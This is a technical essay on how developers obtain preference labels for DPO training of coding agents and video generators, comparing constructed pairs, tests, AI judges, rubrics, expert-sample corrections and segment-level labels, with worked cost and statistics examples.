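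These attempts also make generation expensive again. On ALFWorld, pairs of whole runs took about 30,000 model calls, pairs of continuations about 750,000, and the short pairs in the full method about 221,000. That is practical when a task takes at most 30 turns. For a $10 run split into three parts, making five attempts after each part for both sides takes roughly as much generation as ten full runs, so the developer would spend about $100 per task, not much less than the $150 review.

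### Labels without a reviewer

When developers construct a preference pair, they choose the label before the pair exists. The label therefore records their assumption about what people would prefer, whereas the label in an ordinary pair is evidence about a person's taste. Training on more constructed pairs makes the policy follow the assumption more closely but doesn't test whether it is correct.

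Some labels will be wrong or meaningless. A reversed clip of a man sitting down shows him standing up, which looks natural and conflicts only with the prompt. A calm sea looks much the same in either direction. Human reviewers would split on the sea but agree about a reversed clip of a man walking, and DPO can use that disagreement. If three out of four reviewers prefer one clip, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of log 3, about 1.1. If the same clip is always labelled the winner because of how the pair was constructed, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training pushes for a wider margin on the sea pair as strongly as on the walking pair.

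People's judgement enters these datasets before the pairs are made, when someone decides which real examples to keep. Du and colleagues discarded clips that barely moved, and that choice helped define a good video for every pair that followed. Cheng, Yang and colleagues had people inspect each real clip, and each inspection then served three pairs. This can use reviewers' time efficiently, as long as the developer remembers that reviewers approved each example without comparing it with anything.

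None of the three video papers reports asking people to compare the constructed pairs without knowing which clip was real or undamaged. A small test of this kind would be inexpensive. In the invented agent example, 20 blind reviews would cost $3,000. If all 20 reviewers chose the constructed winner, the true rate of agreement would probably be at least 86%. The reviewers should also give their reasons, because someone might prefer a real clip for its camera work, which would confirm the label without showing that the policy will learn better motion from the pair.

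## Letting metrics and AI judges screen or label

A constructed pair has its label before anyone looks at the outputs. Developers can also save reviewers' time by generating two outputs normally and having software judge them. The software may be an AI judge or a metric, such as a test suite or a measure of how well two shapes match.

A developer can use a metric or AI judge to screen outputs or to label them. In screening, it filters which outputs a person sees, and the person still makes the choice. In labelling, its output replaces the person's choice and is used in training as if it came from a person. Screening out a good run by mistake loses the developer a candidate, while a wrong label trains the policy toward the worse output.

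### Measuring the shape, then asking about looks

DeepMesh is a model that generates 3D meshes, which are surfaces made of triangles, from a cloud of points sampled on an existing shape. Because the original shape is available, software can check how closely a mesh follows it. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMesh*, used the Chamfer distance, which finds the nearest point on the other surface for each sampled point and averages these distances. They built their preference pairs as follows:

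1. The model generates two meshes from the same points.
2. If both have a Chamfer distance above a set threshold, the pair is dropped.
3. If only one mesh is geometrically sound, it becomes the preferred output.
4. If both are sound, volunteers choose the one that looks better.

The metric screens in step 2 and labels in step 3. People judge only the cases that the metric does not rule out.

The team collected 5,000 pairs this way and trained the model on them with DPO. In a user study comparing four models, the version with DPO got 37% of the votes and the version without it got 34%, while two older systems got 19% and 10%. The three-point lead is small, and would be well within chance if the study collected one vote for each of the 100 test meshes. The geometry improved more clearly, with the average Chamfer distance falling 12%, from 0.1001 to 0.0884. So the evidence that DPO helped is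 stronger for the quality the metric measured than for the one the volunteers judged.

The same procedure would work for coding agents, with tests in place of the Chamfer distance. The amount of expert judgement in the data would then depend on how often the agent passes the tests. The table applies the procedure to the invented agent example, with a budget of $20,000, $10 per run and $150 per review. It assumes the two runs pass or fail independently.

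| Share of runs that pass | Pairs dropped | Pairs the tests label | Pairs the specialist labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 492 | 246 | 31 |
| 50% | 87 | 174 | 87 |
| 80% | 7 | 55 | 110 |

Without the tests, the developer could buy 117 specialist comparisons with the same budget. If 80% of runs pass, the developer gives up seven of those comparisons and gains 55 test-labelled pairs, which is a good trade. If only 20% pass, the dataset is more than twice as large, but eight of every nine labels come from the tests, and the policy learns very little about what the specialist values. In practice, two runs on the same task tend to pass or fail together, so the tests would label fewer pairs than the table shows.

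This procedure also puts the threshold strictly ahead of appearance, so a mesh that just misses it loses to any mesh that meets it, however ugly. Users may want that in a file for 3D printing, but volunteers had no say in these comparisons.

### A judge that predicts test results

Tests need a working sandbox and somebody to write them, and they can't rank two runs that both pass. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained an AI judge to do without them. It reads a complete coding trajectory and answers a single question, whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is

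P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

where the two probabilities are those the model gives to each answer as its next token. For training data, the team ran agents based on Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 on several public collections of tasks and labelled every run by its test results. The judge therefore needs no tests when it is used, but it learned what "resolved" means from tests and can inherit their gaps.

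Using SWE-RM to pick one of 32 runs raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

Training such a judge takes a lot of data. With fewer than 5,000 training runs, the results could get worse as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a failed run that the judge scores high enough to choose. Performance improved steadily only above about 20,000 runs. A few hundred expert comparisons would be far too few, so the labels had to come from tests.

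The judge also has to fit the whole run into its context. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the runs, and with 128,000 it could score 99.5%.

### Picking the best run and ranking the rest

While developing SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues found two judges that were almost equally good at choosing among runs. One raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 points and the other by 4.5. But when they used each judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

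An example with four runs shows how this can happen. Two of the runs succeed and two fail.

| | Success 1 | Success 2 | Failure 1 | Failure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Judge B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both judges score a successful run highest, so they would be equally useful to a developer who only wants the best run. But Judge A correctly orders all four pairs of a success and a failure, while Judge B correctly orders only two. Training uses every score, so training on Judge B's scores would reward both failures and discourage the second success.

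The usual measure of this ability is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for Judge A and 0.5, the same as guessing, for Judge B. The two real judges differed in AUC by 0.095. The better one was also three times better calibrated, meaning its scores came closer to the true chance of success. Because the judges differed in both respects, the experiment can't show which difference caused the collapse.

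AUC is the more relevant measure for a developer who wants preference labels, because every pair needs the right order, not just the pairs that contain the best run. SWE-RM's final AUC was 0.77 to 0.78 on Qwen's runs. It was calculated by comparing runs from different tasks as well as runs from the same task, so a judge can score higher by recognising easy tasks. This doesn't help it label a preference pair, where both runs attempt the same task.

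The best training reward combined the judge with the tests. Each run received the judge's score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if it passed the tests, and lost half a point if it didn't finish. A passing run never received less than a failing one, so the judge mainly ranked runs within the passing and failing groups, much as the volunteers did for DeepMesh. An agent trained on this reward solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. On four other benchmarks, the judge alone did about as well as the tests alone. A badly calibrated judge did far worse, with a score of 15.0 on Terminal Bench compared with 31.3 for SWE-RM.

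### A judge trained on the code that users kept

Passing tests is only a proxy for being useful. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has records of what real users did with its agents' work. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, which they call a critic, on about 38,000 conversations. They split the conversations into about 152,000 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent declared itself finished.

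The study's main measure of success is code survival, the share of lines written in a piece of work that remain in the final version merged into the project. If an agent writes 200 lines and the user replaces 150 of them before merging, survival is 25%. Survival is close to a revealed preference and requires no reviewer time. But only 4% of the pieces of work had a survival figure, because most could not be traced to a merged change.

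To make use of the other 96%, the team listed 24 features visible in the record itself, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little, or a user asking to undo the work. OpenAI's o3 model marked these features on every piece without being told whether the code survived. The team then trained the critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict both the features and the survival.

The next table shows how well different versions did. The first column gives the AUC on real use. The second gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved when the critic picks one of eight runs, counting only the 148 tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed.

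| Training of the critic | AUC for code survival | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| With survival labels from real use | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| With survival labels and the 24 features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

A critic trained only on benchmark runs predicted what users would keep no better than guessing. It also did worse than random choice on the benchmark, which suggests that 4,238 training runs were too few, in line with what Shum and colleagues found.

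Much of the critic's 15.9-point gain over random choice may come from telling two models apart. Of the eight runs for each task, four came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. When the critic chose among four runs by the same model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. A developer who samples both outputs from the current policy should expect a gain closer to these smaller figures.

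Adding the 24 features did not always help. The best version counted a piece of work as a success only if all of its code survived. With two other ways of using the survival figure, adding the features lowered the AUC to 0.51 and 0.54. An AUC of 0.69 is a real signal about users' behaviour, but a weak one for labelling individual pairs.

### Long runs with many tools

Few developers have 20,000 tested runs or a record of what users kept. An alternative is to ask a general-purpose model which of two runs is better. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark for this task with 1,171 pairs of runs in which an agent used external tools. In some pairs, the worse run contains a genuine mistake. In others, it is a good run that the team damaged slightly, for example by having the agent ignore a changed budget.

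Qwen-Plus, the best of the judges tested, chose the better run 69.96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No judge was good at every kind of task. GPT-5 was right 84.8% of the time on cases where an agent should refuse a harmful request, but only 45.8% of the time on the hardest plans with several user turns. Qwen-Plus scored 55.9% and 68.8% on the same two kinds of task.

Accuracy fell sharply for inputs above 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than guessing. Models that compare two runs side by side suffered most, since they have to read both at once, while reward models that score one run at a time declined more gradually. Most runs in the benchmark are short, averaging under 7,000 tokens even in the hardest group, so the drop rests on a small number of pairs. It is still a warning to anyone planning to compare two 131,000-token trajectories in one prompt. (Shorter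 inputs also make it easier for vision-language models to label a video segment by segment.)

The kinds of mistakes matter more for training than the average. The judges tended to:

- prefer runs with unnecessary tool calls to short, direct answers;
- reward an agent for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request;
- give credit for repeating a failed call exactly, as if it were an attempt to fix the problem;
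- overlook a harmful final step that followed a series of harmless ones.

A policy trained on such labels would learn, for example, to pad its runs with tool calls.

The benchmark's labels come mostly from AI models. Three judges scored every run, the team threw out cases that stayed ambiguous, and another model had to confirm each preference. In an audit of 291 pairs, two people agreed well with each other about which run was better, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This shows that people can identify the better run in these pairs, but it is less direct evidence that the AI judges did so.

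### How close AI judges come to experts

The best evidence on how closely an AI judge matches experts on long professional work comes from GDPval, a benchmark in which each comparison took experts over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5 that agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

Agreement is 1 − |H − A|, where H and A are the expert's and the grader's verdicts. A verdict is 1 if the model's document is better than the human professional's, 0 if it is worse, and 0.5 for a tie. Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement, so the grader is 15.7 points above chance and a second expert is 20.8 points above. The grader's margin over chance is about three quarters of the second expert's.

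We can estimate accuracy from agreement if we assume that every comparison has a right answer, nobody declares a tie, and errors are independent. If an expert is right with probability a, two experts agree with probability a² + (1−a)². Setting this to 0.708 gives a = 0.82. If the grader is right with probability b, it agrees with an expert with probability ab + (1−a)(1−b), and setting this to 0.657 gives b = 0.74. Under these assumptions, the grader is about eight points less accurate than an expert, compared with a five-point gap in agreement.

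Even an eight-point gap would be a small drawback if the grader saved an hour of an expert's time, but three details make it less attractive for preference learning. It agreed less with experts on documents from OpenAI's own stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that models favour their own outputs. A developer whose judge and policy come from the same family would face this problem. Agreement was also highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so the labels are likely to get worse as the policy improves. Finally, each comparison was between a model's document and a person's, and two documents from the same policy would usually be more alike.

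The team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them. The reasons included that it had no internet access and could run only Python.

AI judges are much further behind on research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each group of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The team kept the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers agreed with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%.

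With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and nearly all the models are statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal by the reader's estimate, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web.

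Being good at other work doesn't seem to make a model a much better judge. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for agents. The test is too small to rank individual models reliably, but its results don't suggest that general progress alone is fixing the problem. A judge probably does better on GDPval because it can check a finished spreadsheet against the instructions, whereas the value of a research proposal depends on work that nobody has done yet. The 66% from GDPval is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of output, and a developer needs to measure the judge on the tasks it will judge.

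In TASTE, discussion and filtering for confidence together raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%, before the team also filtered for score gaps. Some disagreements turned out to be misreadings. Paying two experts to discuss one comparison for a few minutes may be worth more than paying for another, if the first label would otherwise be close to random.

### Rubrics and direct preferences

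Whoever the judge is, the developer has to decide what kind of judgment to ask for. The judge can use a rubric to score one output at a time on each criterion, or give a direct preference, which only means picking the better of two outputs overall.

The clearest test of preferences against rubric scores on expert work is *JudgmentBench* (2026), a Snorkel AI project with Stanford and the legal AI company Harvey. Practising attorneys judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, giving 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The researchers had deliberately produced the answers at three levels of quality and checked which method recovered the intended order. Preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with that order, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores. Preferences also took the attorneys less than half the time. AI graders, too, recovered the order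 better with preferences than with rubric scores.

The project valued the attorneys' time at about $242,000. If that sum covers only the judging, and a preference took at most half as long as a rubric score, each preference cost no more than about $53 and each rubric score at least $105.

The test's design may partly explain a gap this wide. The correct ranking was the one the researchers intended, so a rubric that did not cover the flaws in the weaker answers would fail even if the attorneys applied it perfectly. But rubrics in general have this weakness, because someone has to list the criteria in advance, and a reader comparing two contracts can notice a problem that nobody listed.

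If a developer wants an AI to score outputs one at a time, a simple rubric seems best. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods with five language models on four sets of expert-graded answers. Giving the model a single complete rubric worked better than breaking the rubric into separate questions or having software rewrite the prompt. In several cases, the single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

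Rubrics are still useful for describing how an agent should work. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that an agent can pass the tests even if it calls the same tool repeatedly or introduces a bug and repairs it later. An agent may also write a careful script to reproduce the problem and then fail because of one small slip. Their rubric gives equal weight to following a sensible workflow, gathering useful information, planning with what the agent has already learned, and avoiding careless errors. A judge model that can see the correct solution uses the rubric to choose among possible continuations of an unfinished run. The team keeps the completed run for training only if it passes the tests. Training on these runs gave better test results than training on runs selected by tests alone.

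For longer continuations, the same judge compares candidates in pairs using the rubric, so the two forms can be combined. A human reviewer could also read the criteria first but give only an overall preference. The criteria would focus the reviewer on the right things, and the developer wouldn't have to set the weight of each one beforehand.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A developer who has both AI and expert labels can use the expert labels to measure the AI judge's bias and subtract it. Let f be the AI judge's label and h the expert's. With AI labels on all N pairs and expert labels on a random sample of n, the corrected average is

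(average of f over all N pairs) + (average of h − f over the n sampled pairs)

Survey statisticians know this as a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers as the simplest case of prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 pairs of agent runs left over from evaluations, each with one run by a new version of the agent and one by the old version. A label is 1 if the new version's run is better and 0 if it is worse. The AI judge prefers the new version in 62% of the pairs. A specialist then reviews 100 pairs chosen at random:

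| | Specialist prefers new | Specialist prefers old |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge prefers new | 46 | 15 |
| AI judge prefers old | 5 | 34 |

The difference h − f is 0 whenever the two agree, −1 in the 15 cases where only the judge prefers the new version, and +1 in the five opposite cases. Its average is (5 − 15)/100, or −10 points. The corrected estimate is 62% − 10% = 52%, so the apparent clear improvement is close to a tie.

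The specialist's 100 labels alone would have given an estimate of 51%, with a standard error of 5 points. The corrected estimate, which also uses the AI labels, has a standard error of about 4.4 points. That is roughly the precision of 130 expert reviews, so most of it still comes from the specialist's 100. Having the AI judge all 2,000 pairs would cost about $1,600 at the token price assumed earlier, as much as 11 reviews, and the added precision is equivalent to about 30 reviews, so it is worth buying.

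The size of the gain depends almost entirely on how often the judge and the expert agree. The table covers the case where N is very large, both prefer each version half the time, and the judge's errors cancel out on average.

| Agreement with the expert | What 100 reviews are worth with the simple correction | With a weight on the AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63 | 104 |
| 66% | 74 | 111 |
| 80% | 125 | 156 |
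| 90% | 250 | 278 |

When the AI judge agrees with experts less than 75% of the time, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the judge, because the differences vary more than the expert's labels do. Multiplying f by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, with a smaller weight for a less reliable judge, prevents this loss of precision. However, at the levels of agreement reported for GDPval and TASTE, the AI labels then add hardly any precision. A judge needs to agree with experts around 90% of the time before it replaces most of their work.

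The correction fixes an average but doesn't show which of the other 1,900 labels are wrong. Since the DPO loss is also an average over pairs, a developer could in principle correct it the same way. Let m be the implicit reward margin in favour of the output that the AI judge chose. The loss on the AI label is −log σ(m), and the loss on the opposite label is −log σ(−m), which equals m − log σ(m). If n is the number of pairs the expert reviewed, the correction adds m/n for each pair on which the expert disagrees with the judge and nothing for the rest. With n = 100, each added term has 20 times the weight of an ordinary pair among the 2,000. The term also has no lower limit, so the policy could keep reducing the loss by making the margins on the 20 disputed pairs more and more negative. A developer would have to cap the term or stop training early. A safer use of the 100 reviews is to look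 at what the disputed pairs have in common, repair the judge's instructions, and then draw a fresh random sample to check the result.

### Why the sample must be random

The correction works only if the judge's average error is the same in the sample as in the whole set. Suppose the AI judge is confident about 1,600 of the 2,000 pairs and unsure about 400. It overrates the new version by 5 points on the confident pairs and by 30 points on the unsure ones. Its overall bias is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points, as in the example.

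A developer may well prefer to send the specialist the pairs the judge labeled with low confidence, since those labels most need checking. The measured bias would then be 30 points, and the corrected estimate would be 62% − 30% = 32%. If the specialist saw only high-confidence pairs, the estimate would be 57%. Both estimates are wrong, and reviewing more pairs of the same kind would not bring either closer to the correct 52%.

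For the same reason, comparisons chosen by an acquisition rule can't also serve as the sample for the correction. A judge is most likely to err on small-margin pairs, so a sample of them would overstate its overall error rate.

Pairs can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the developer knows each chance and none is zero. The specialist could review 50 of the 400 unsure pairs and 50 of the 1,600 confident ones. Each reviewed pair then represents 8 pairs in the first group or 32 in the second. Weighting the average differences of −30 and −5 points by group size again gives (400 × −30 + 1,600 × −5) / 2,000 = −10 points.

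An audit sample is a set of outputs drawn at random with known probabilities and reviewed regardless of the automatic judgement. The specialist should not see the AI label before choosing, since it could sway the choice and hide the errors the sample is meant to measure. If the developer also uses a screen, they have to draw the sample before screening, because the screen and the judge may make the same errors.

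## Getting several labels from one reviewed output

A specialist who spends two hours comparing two agent runs will know where each agent went wrong and whether it recovered, but an ordinary preference label records only which run was better. If the reviewer also says which parts were better, the developer gets more training data from runs it has already paid for. A preference about one part of an output, such as one second of video or one agent step, is called a segment label.

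### What one verdict leaves open

In DPO, the implicit reward margin of a run is a sum over everything the agent wrote, so each update pushes up every step of the winning run and pushes down every step of the losing run. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* that every action gets the same signal whatever it contributed. If the winner took 60 steps and three of them were mistakes, training reinforces the mistakes too. With many thousands of pairs this partly averages out, because mistakes turn up more often in losing runs, but a developer with a hundred pairs can't count on that.

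Faults can also cancel when a reviewer compares whole clips. Suppose one video has a deformed hand in its first second and the other has the same fault in its fourth. The feature differences for those two seconds are equal and opposite, so they add up to zero in the g of the information formula p(1−p) · g gᵀ. The reviewer is equally likely to prefer either clip, and the label gives the policy no information about hands. Separate labels on the first and fourth seconds would each show a preference for the normal hand.

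A further problem is that long outputs can differ by a lot in total, which pushes the logistic curve to its flat end, where a label carries little information. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) works this out for yes-or-no feedback. It proves that the reward lost while learning depends on

exp(H · r_max / 2m)

where H is the number of steps, r_max is the largest reward for one step, and m is the number of segments that get their own verdict. With 24 steps and an r_max of 0.5, this factor is about 403 for a single verdict, 4.5 for four segments and 1.3 for a verdict on every step. In simulations, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) likewise found that shorter segments made yes-or-no answers more informative. If the reviewer gives each segment a numerical score instead, more segments hardly help, since a score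 does not flatten out in this way.

### Short clips and summaries of summaries

People have labelled parts of outputs since the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by having people compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which were collected in under an hour. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments that asked about whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time.

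Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest clip length at which reviewing time was already proportional to length. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Each longer clip was more useful but gave less information per frame, so they didn't want clips longer than necessary. The chosen length did not suit the game Qbert, where the agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

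*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to books averaging over 100,000 words. A model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At any level, a labeller compared two summaries of the same input and judged them only against that input, which above the lowest level was a series of model-written summaries. Having people read the whole book for each label would have cost over 50 times as much.

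### Two videos that stay in step

To compare two videos second by second, a reviewer needs the same thing to be happening in both. Two clips generated separately from one prompt rarely allow this, since a dancer may be turning in one and standing still in the other. *DenseDPO* describes a way of making pairs that match:

1. The team takes a real video x and mixes it with random noise ε, giving (1 − η)x + ηε, with η between 0.65 and 0.8.
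2. It does this twice with different noise, and the generator removes the noise from both copies.
3. Reviewers compare the two five-second clips one second at a time, choosing a winner or a tie for each second.

The clips' layout and movement come from the real video instead of the generator's early steps, so the clips move alike and differ in details such as fingers and faces. Skipping those steps also cuts denoising by 20–35%.

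Let m_f be the part of the implicit reward margin that comes from second *f*, measured in favour of the first clip. Let l_f be +1 if reviewers preferred the first clip in that second, −1 if they preferred the second clip, and 0 for a tie. The loss for the pair is

−log σ( Σ l_f · m_f )

The code printed with the paper differs slightly from the formula. It applies −log σ to each untied second separately and averages the results. Suppose the policy agrees with the reviewers about one second by a margin of 2 and disagrees with them about another by the same margin. In the formula, the two margins cancel, and both seconds get a weight of 0.5. In the code, the second where the policy disagrees with the reviewers gets about seven times the weight of the other, which is probably what a developer would want.

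For ordinary DPO, people labelled 30,000 pairs of separately generated clips, and about two thirds were ties. Labelling 10,000 matched pairs second by second took about as long, so reviewers could give five one-second labels in roughly the time needed for three whole-clip verdicts. More than 80% of the matched pairs had at least one untied second. In over 60% of them, each clip won at least one second and lost at least one. A single verdict on such a pair would have to be a tie or a win for a clip with visible faults, and DPO would then reinforce those faults.

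Segment labels save the most money when generation is the main expense, because they get more out of each output. If one verdict costs *r*, an ordinary pair costs 2g + r and a pair with five segment labels costs 2g + 3r. In the invented generation-heavy example, $20,000 buys 80 ordinary pairs or 57 with segment labels. If the shares of usable pairs were the same as in the video study, about 27 of the ordinary pairs and 46 of the segment-labeled pairs would be usable. With agent runs, the same budget buys 117 ordinary pairs or 42 with segment labels, of which about 39 and 34 would be usable.

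### The preference for slow motion

The matched pairs also deal with a bias in the reviewers' choices. Current generators make clean clips only when little moves, so people tend to choose a nearly still clip over a lively one that has, for example, a distorted leg. DPO then teaches the model to generate less motion. The table gives automatic scores for the *DenseDPO* experiments, and the first two columns of scores are from VideoJAM-bench. "Dynamic degree" measures the amount of motion, and the prompts in both benchmarks call for a lot of it.

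| Training | Match to prompt | Visual quality | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Dynamic degree, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.192 | 84.2 | 83.7 |
| Ordinary DPO, 30,000 pairs | 0.867 | 0.371 | 80.3 | 72.6 |
| Matched pairs, one label each, 30,000 pairs | 0.843 | 0.341 | 84.7 | 80.0 |
| Matched pairs, a label per second, 10,000 pairs | 0.863 | 0.376 | 85.4 | 84.7 |

Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the quality score but lowered the motion score on MotionBench by 11 points. Matching the pairs restored most of the motion but reduced quality somewhat, and the segment labels recovered that lost quality with a third of the pairs. In a user study, people rated the final model clearly higher than ordinary DPO on motion and about the same on everything else.

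A drop in motion after training is indirect evidence about what reviewers like. The paper also tests two reward models on 10,000 generated clips, each paired with a frozen copy made by repeating one frame. VisionReward, whose weights are fitted to people's overall preferences, scored the frozen copy higher about 70% of the time. VideoReward, which weights its quality dimensions equally, did so less than 21% of the time. Collecting a separate judgement on motion would therefore be another way to limit the bias.

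Matching also has drawbacks. If both clips have similar motion, the labels can't teach the model to generate more of it, only to leave it unchanged. The clips also share many pixels, which causes the unlearning mentioned earlier. A fault in one corner makes the model's predictions slightly worse over the rest of the frame, so in the areas both clips share, the push away from the loser outweighs the pull towards the winner. The team confirmed the first part of this explanation on 5,195 photographs with a blurred patch in the middle. The more they blurred the patch, the larger the prediction error outside it. Segment labels reduce this unlearning because the loss excludes tied seconds.

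The two clips also need the same amount of noise. When one clip kept more of the real video than the other, people usually preferred it. The DPO loss fell quickly on such pairs, but the videos got no better. The team suspects that the policy learned a shortcut, recognising a statistical trace of the procedure, as can happen when developers pair real footage with generated clips.

### Label noise, label quantity and segment length

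The gain from segment labels must come from knowing which seconds were better, rather than from reviewers being more careful with one-second clips. To test this, the team reduced the segment labels to one label per pair by majority vote and trained on those. The quality score was 0.342, compared with 0.376 for the full set of segment labels, and was no better than training on verdicts for whole clips. The majority-vote labels and the full set came from the same clips and the same reviewers' judgements.

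The next table shows what happened when the team reversed some of the labels at random or changed their number.

| Segment labels | Match to prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.654 |
| Standard set | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 |
| 20% reversed | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 |
| Half as many | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 |
| 40% reversed | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 |

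In *DenseDPO*, reversing 40% of the labels did more harm than halving the set, but reversing 20% did less. The paper suggests from the 40% result that the quality of labels may matter more than their quantity. That rate is extreme, since by the formula (1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction reversed, it leaves only 4% of the information in a label on an evenly matched pair. A rate of 20% is more realistic, so the paper's remark doesn't settle whether a developer would do better with quick labels or half as many careful ones.

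Half-second labels worked about as well as one-second labels but cost twice as much. Two-second labels were a little worse on every measure. The team tested these lengths on 5,000 pairs with five-second clips, so the best label length for a minute of footage could well be different.

### AI labels for one-second clips

Short segments are also easier for an AI judge. OpenAI's o3 agreed with people on 53% of whole five-second clips, barely better than guessing, and on 70% of single seconds. A majority vote over its single-second judgements raised its agreement on whole clips to 71%, compared with 62% for VisionReward, which had been fine-tuned on human judgements of videos. About 10 points of o3's accuracy on single seconds came from asking it twice, with the order of the clips swapped, and counting a changed answer as a tie.

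A model trained on o3's segment labels scored 0.368 for visual quality, close to the 0.376 reached with human labels. But it needed 55,000 labelled pairs instead of 10,000, which is worthwhile if generation is cheap but not at $100 per output. o3 could spot a deformed face but couldn't interpret a cartwheel or a tennis stroke, partly because neither fits into one second.

### Steps and subtasks in agent runs

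An agent run has natural parts, such as finding the bug or writing the fix, but they don't come at fixed intervals. Gao and colleagues' Hierarchical Preference Learning trains on comparisons of whole runs, continuations from a given step and short groups of actions, with a separate DPO loss for each. Training minimises the sum of these losses and a loss for imitating the expert.

Comparing whole runs gives a reliable label, but one that is hard to trace to any one decision. Comparisons of single steps are more specific but noisy, because each rests on only a few simulated completions. Comparisons of groups of actions fall in between. For example, "Walk to the fridge, open it, take the apple" has a clear value as a unit, while opening the fridge has little value if nothing follows. When Gao and colleagues removed one loss at a time, performance fell most without the group comparisons, but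 all three losses contributed.

How the runs were divided into groups of actions made some difference. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3 when GPT-4o divided the runs into subtasks, 66.9 when they were cut wherever the model was unusually uncertain about its next action, 66.3 with groups of three actions, and 65.2 with three equal parts. The uncertainty rule would be a reasonable default, since it needs no second model and scored 0.4 points lower than GPT-4o's subtasks. But the ranking changed with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where three equal parts came second.

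The paper also gives a proof that groups of the right length have much less variance than the other comparisons, with almost no added bias. The proof is little help in these experiments because, with a discount factor of 0.99 and plausible values for the other constants, the formula gives a group length of over 500 actions, while the tasks last at most 30 turns.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) warns that a segment's label does not determine the scores of its individual steps. Suppose a five-step segment deserves a total score of +2. Each step may be worth 0.4, or one step may be worth +6 and the other four −1 each. Both sets of step scores fit the label equally well. Many methods nevertheless train a scoring model on whole segments and then use it to score single steps, so the policy learns from whichever set the model happens to produce.

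Their method, PAWS, therefore keeps the segment as the unit throughout. The scoring model gives each segment τ a total A(τ), and the policy learns to imitate the segments in the dataset, each with weight exp(A(τ) / λ). At λ = 1, a segment with a score of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a score of 0. A large λ weights all segments almost equally, while a very small one gives nearly all the weight to a few. Taranovic and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier methods on simulated robots, with a program supplying the labels. Because PAWS does not distinguish the steps within a segment, the reviewer has to choose segments small enough to be worth imitating or avoiding as a unit.

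### Step 40 has no counterpart

Second 4 of one matched video shows the same moment as second 4 of the other, but the steps of two agent runs don't line up this way. If two coding agents start the same task and diverge at step 5, then by step 40 one may be running tests on its fix while the other is still reading the configuration. Asking which step 40 is better makes no sense, because the right action depends on what the agent has already done.

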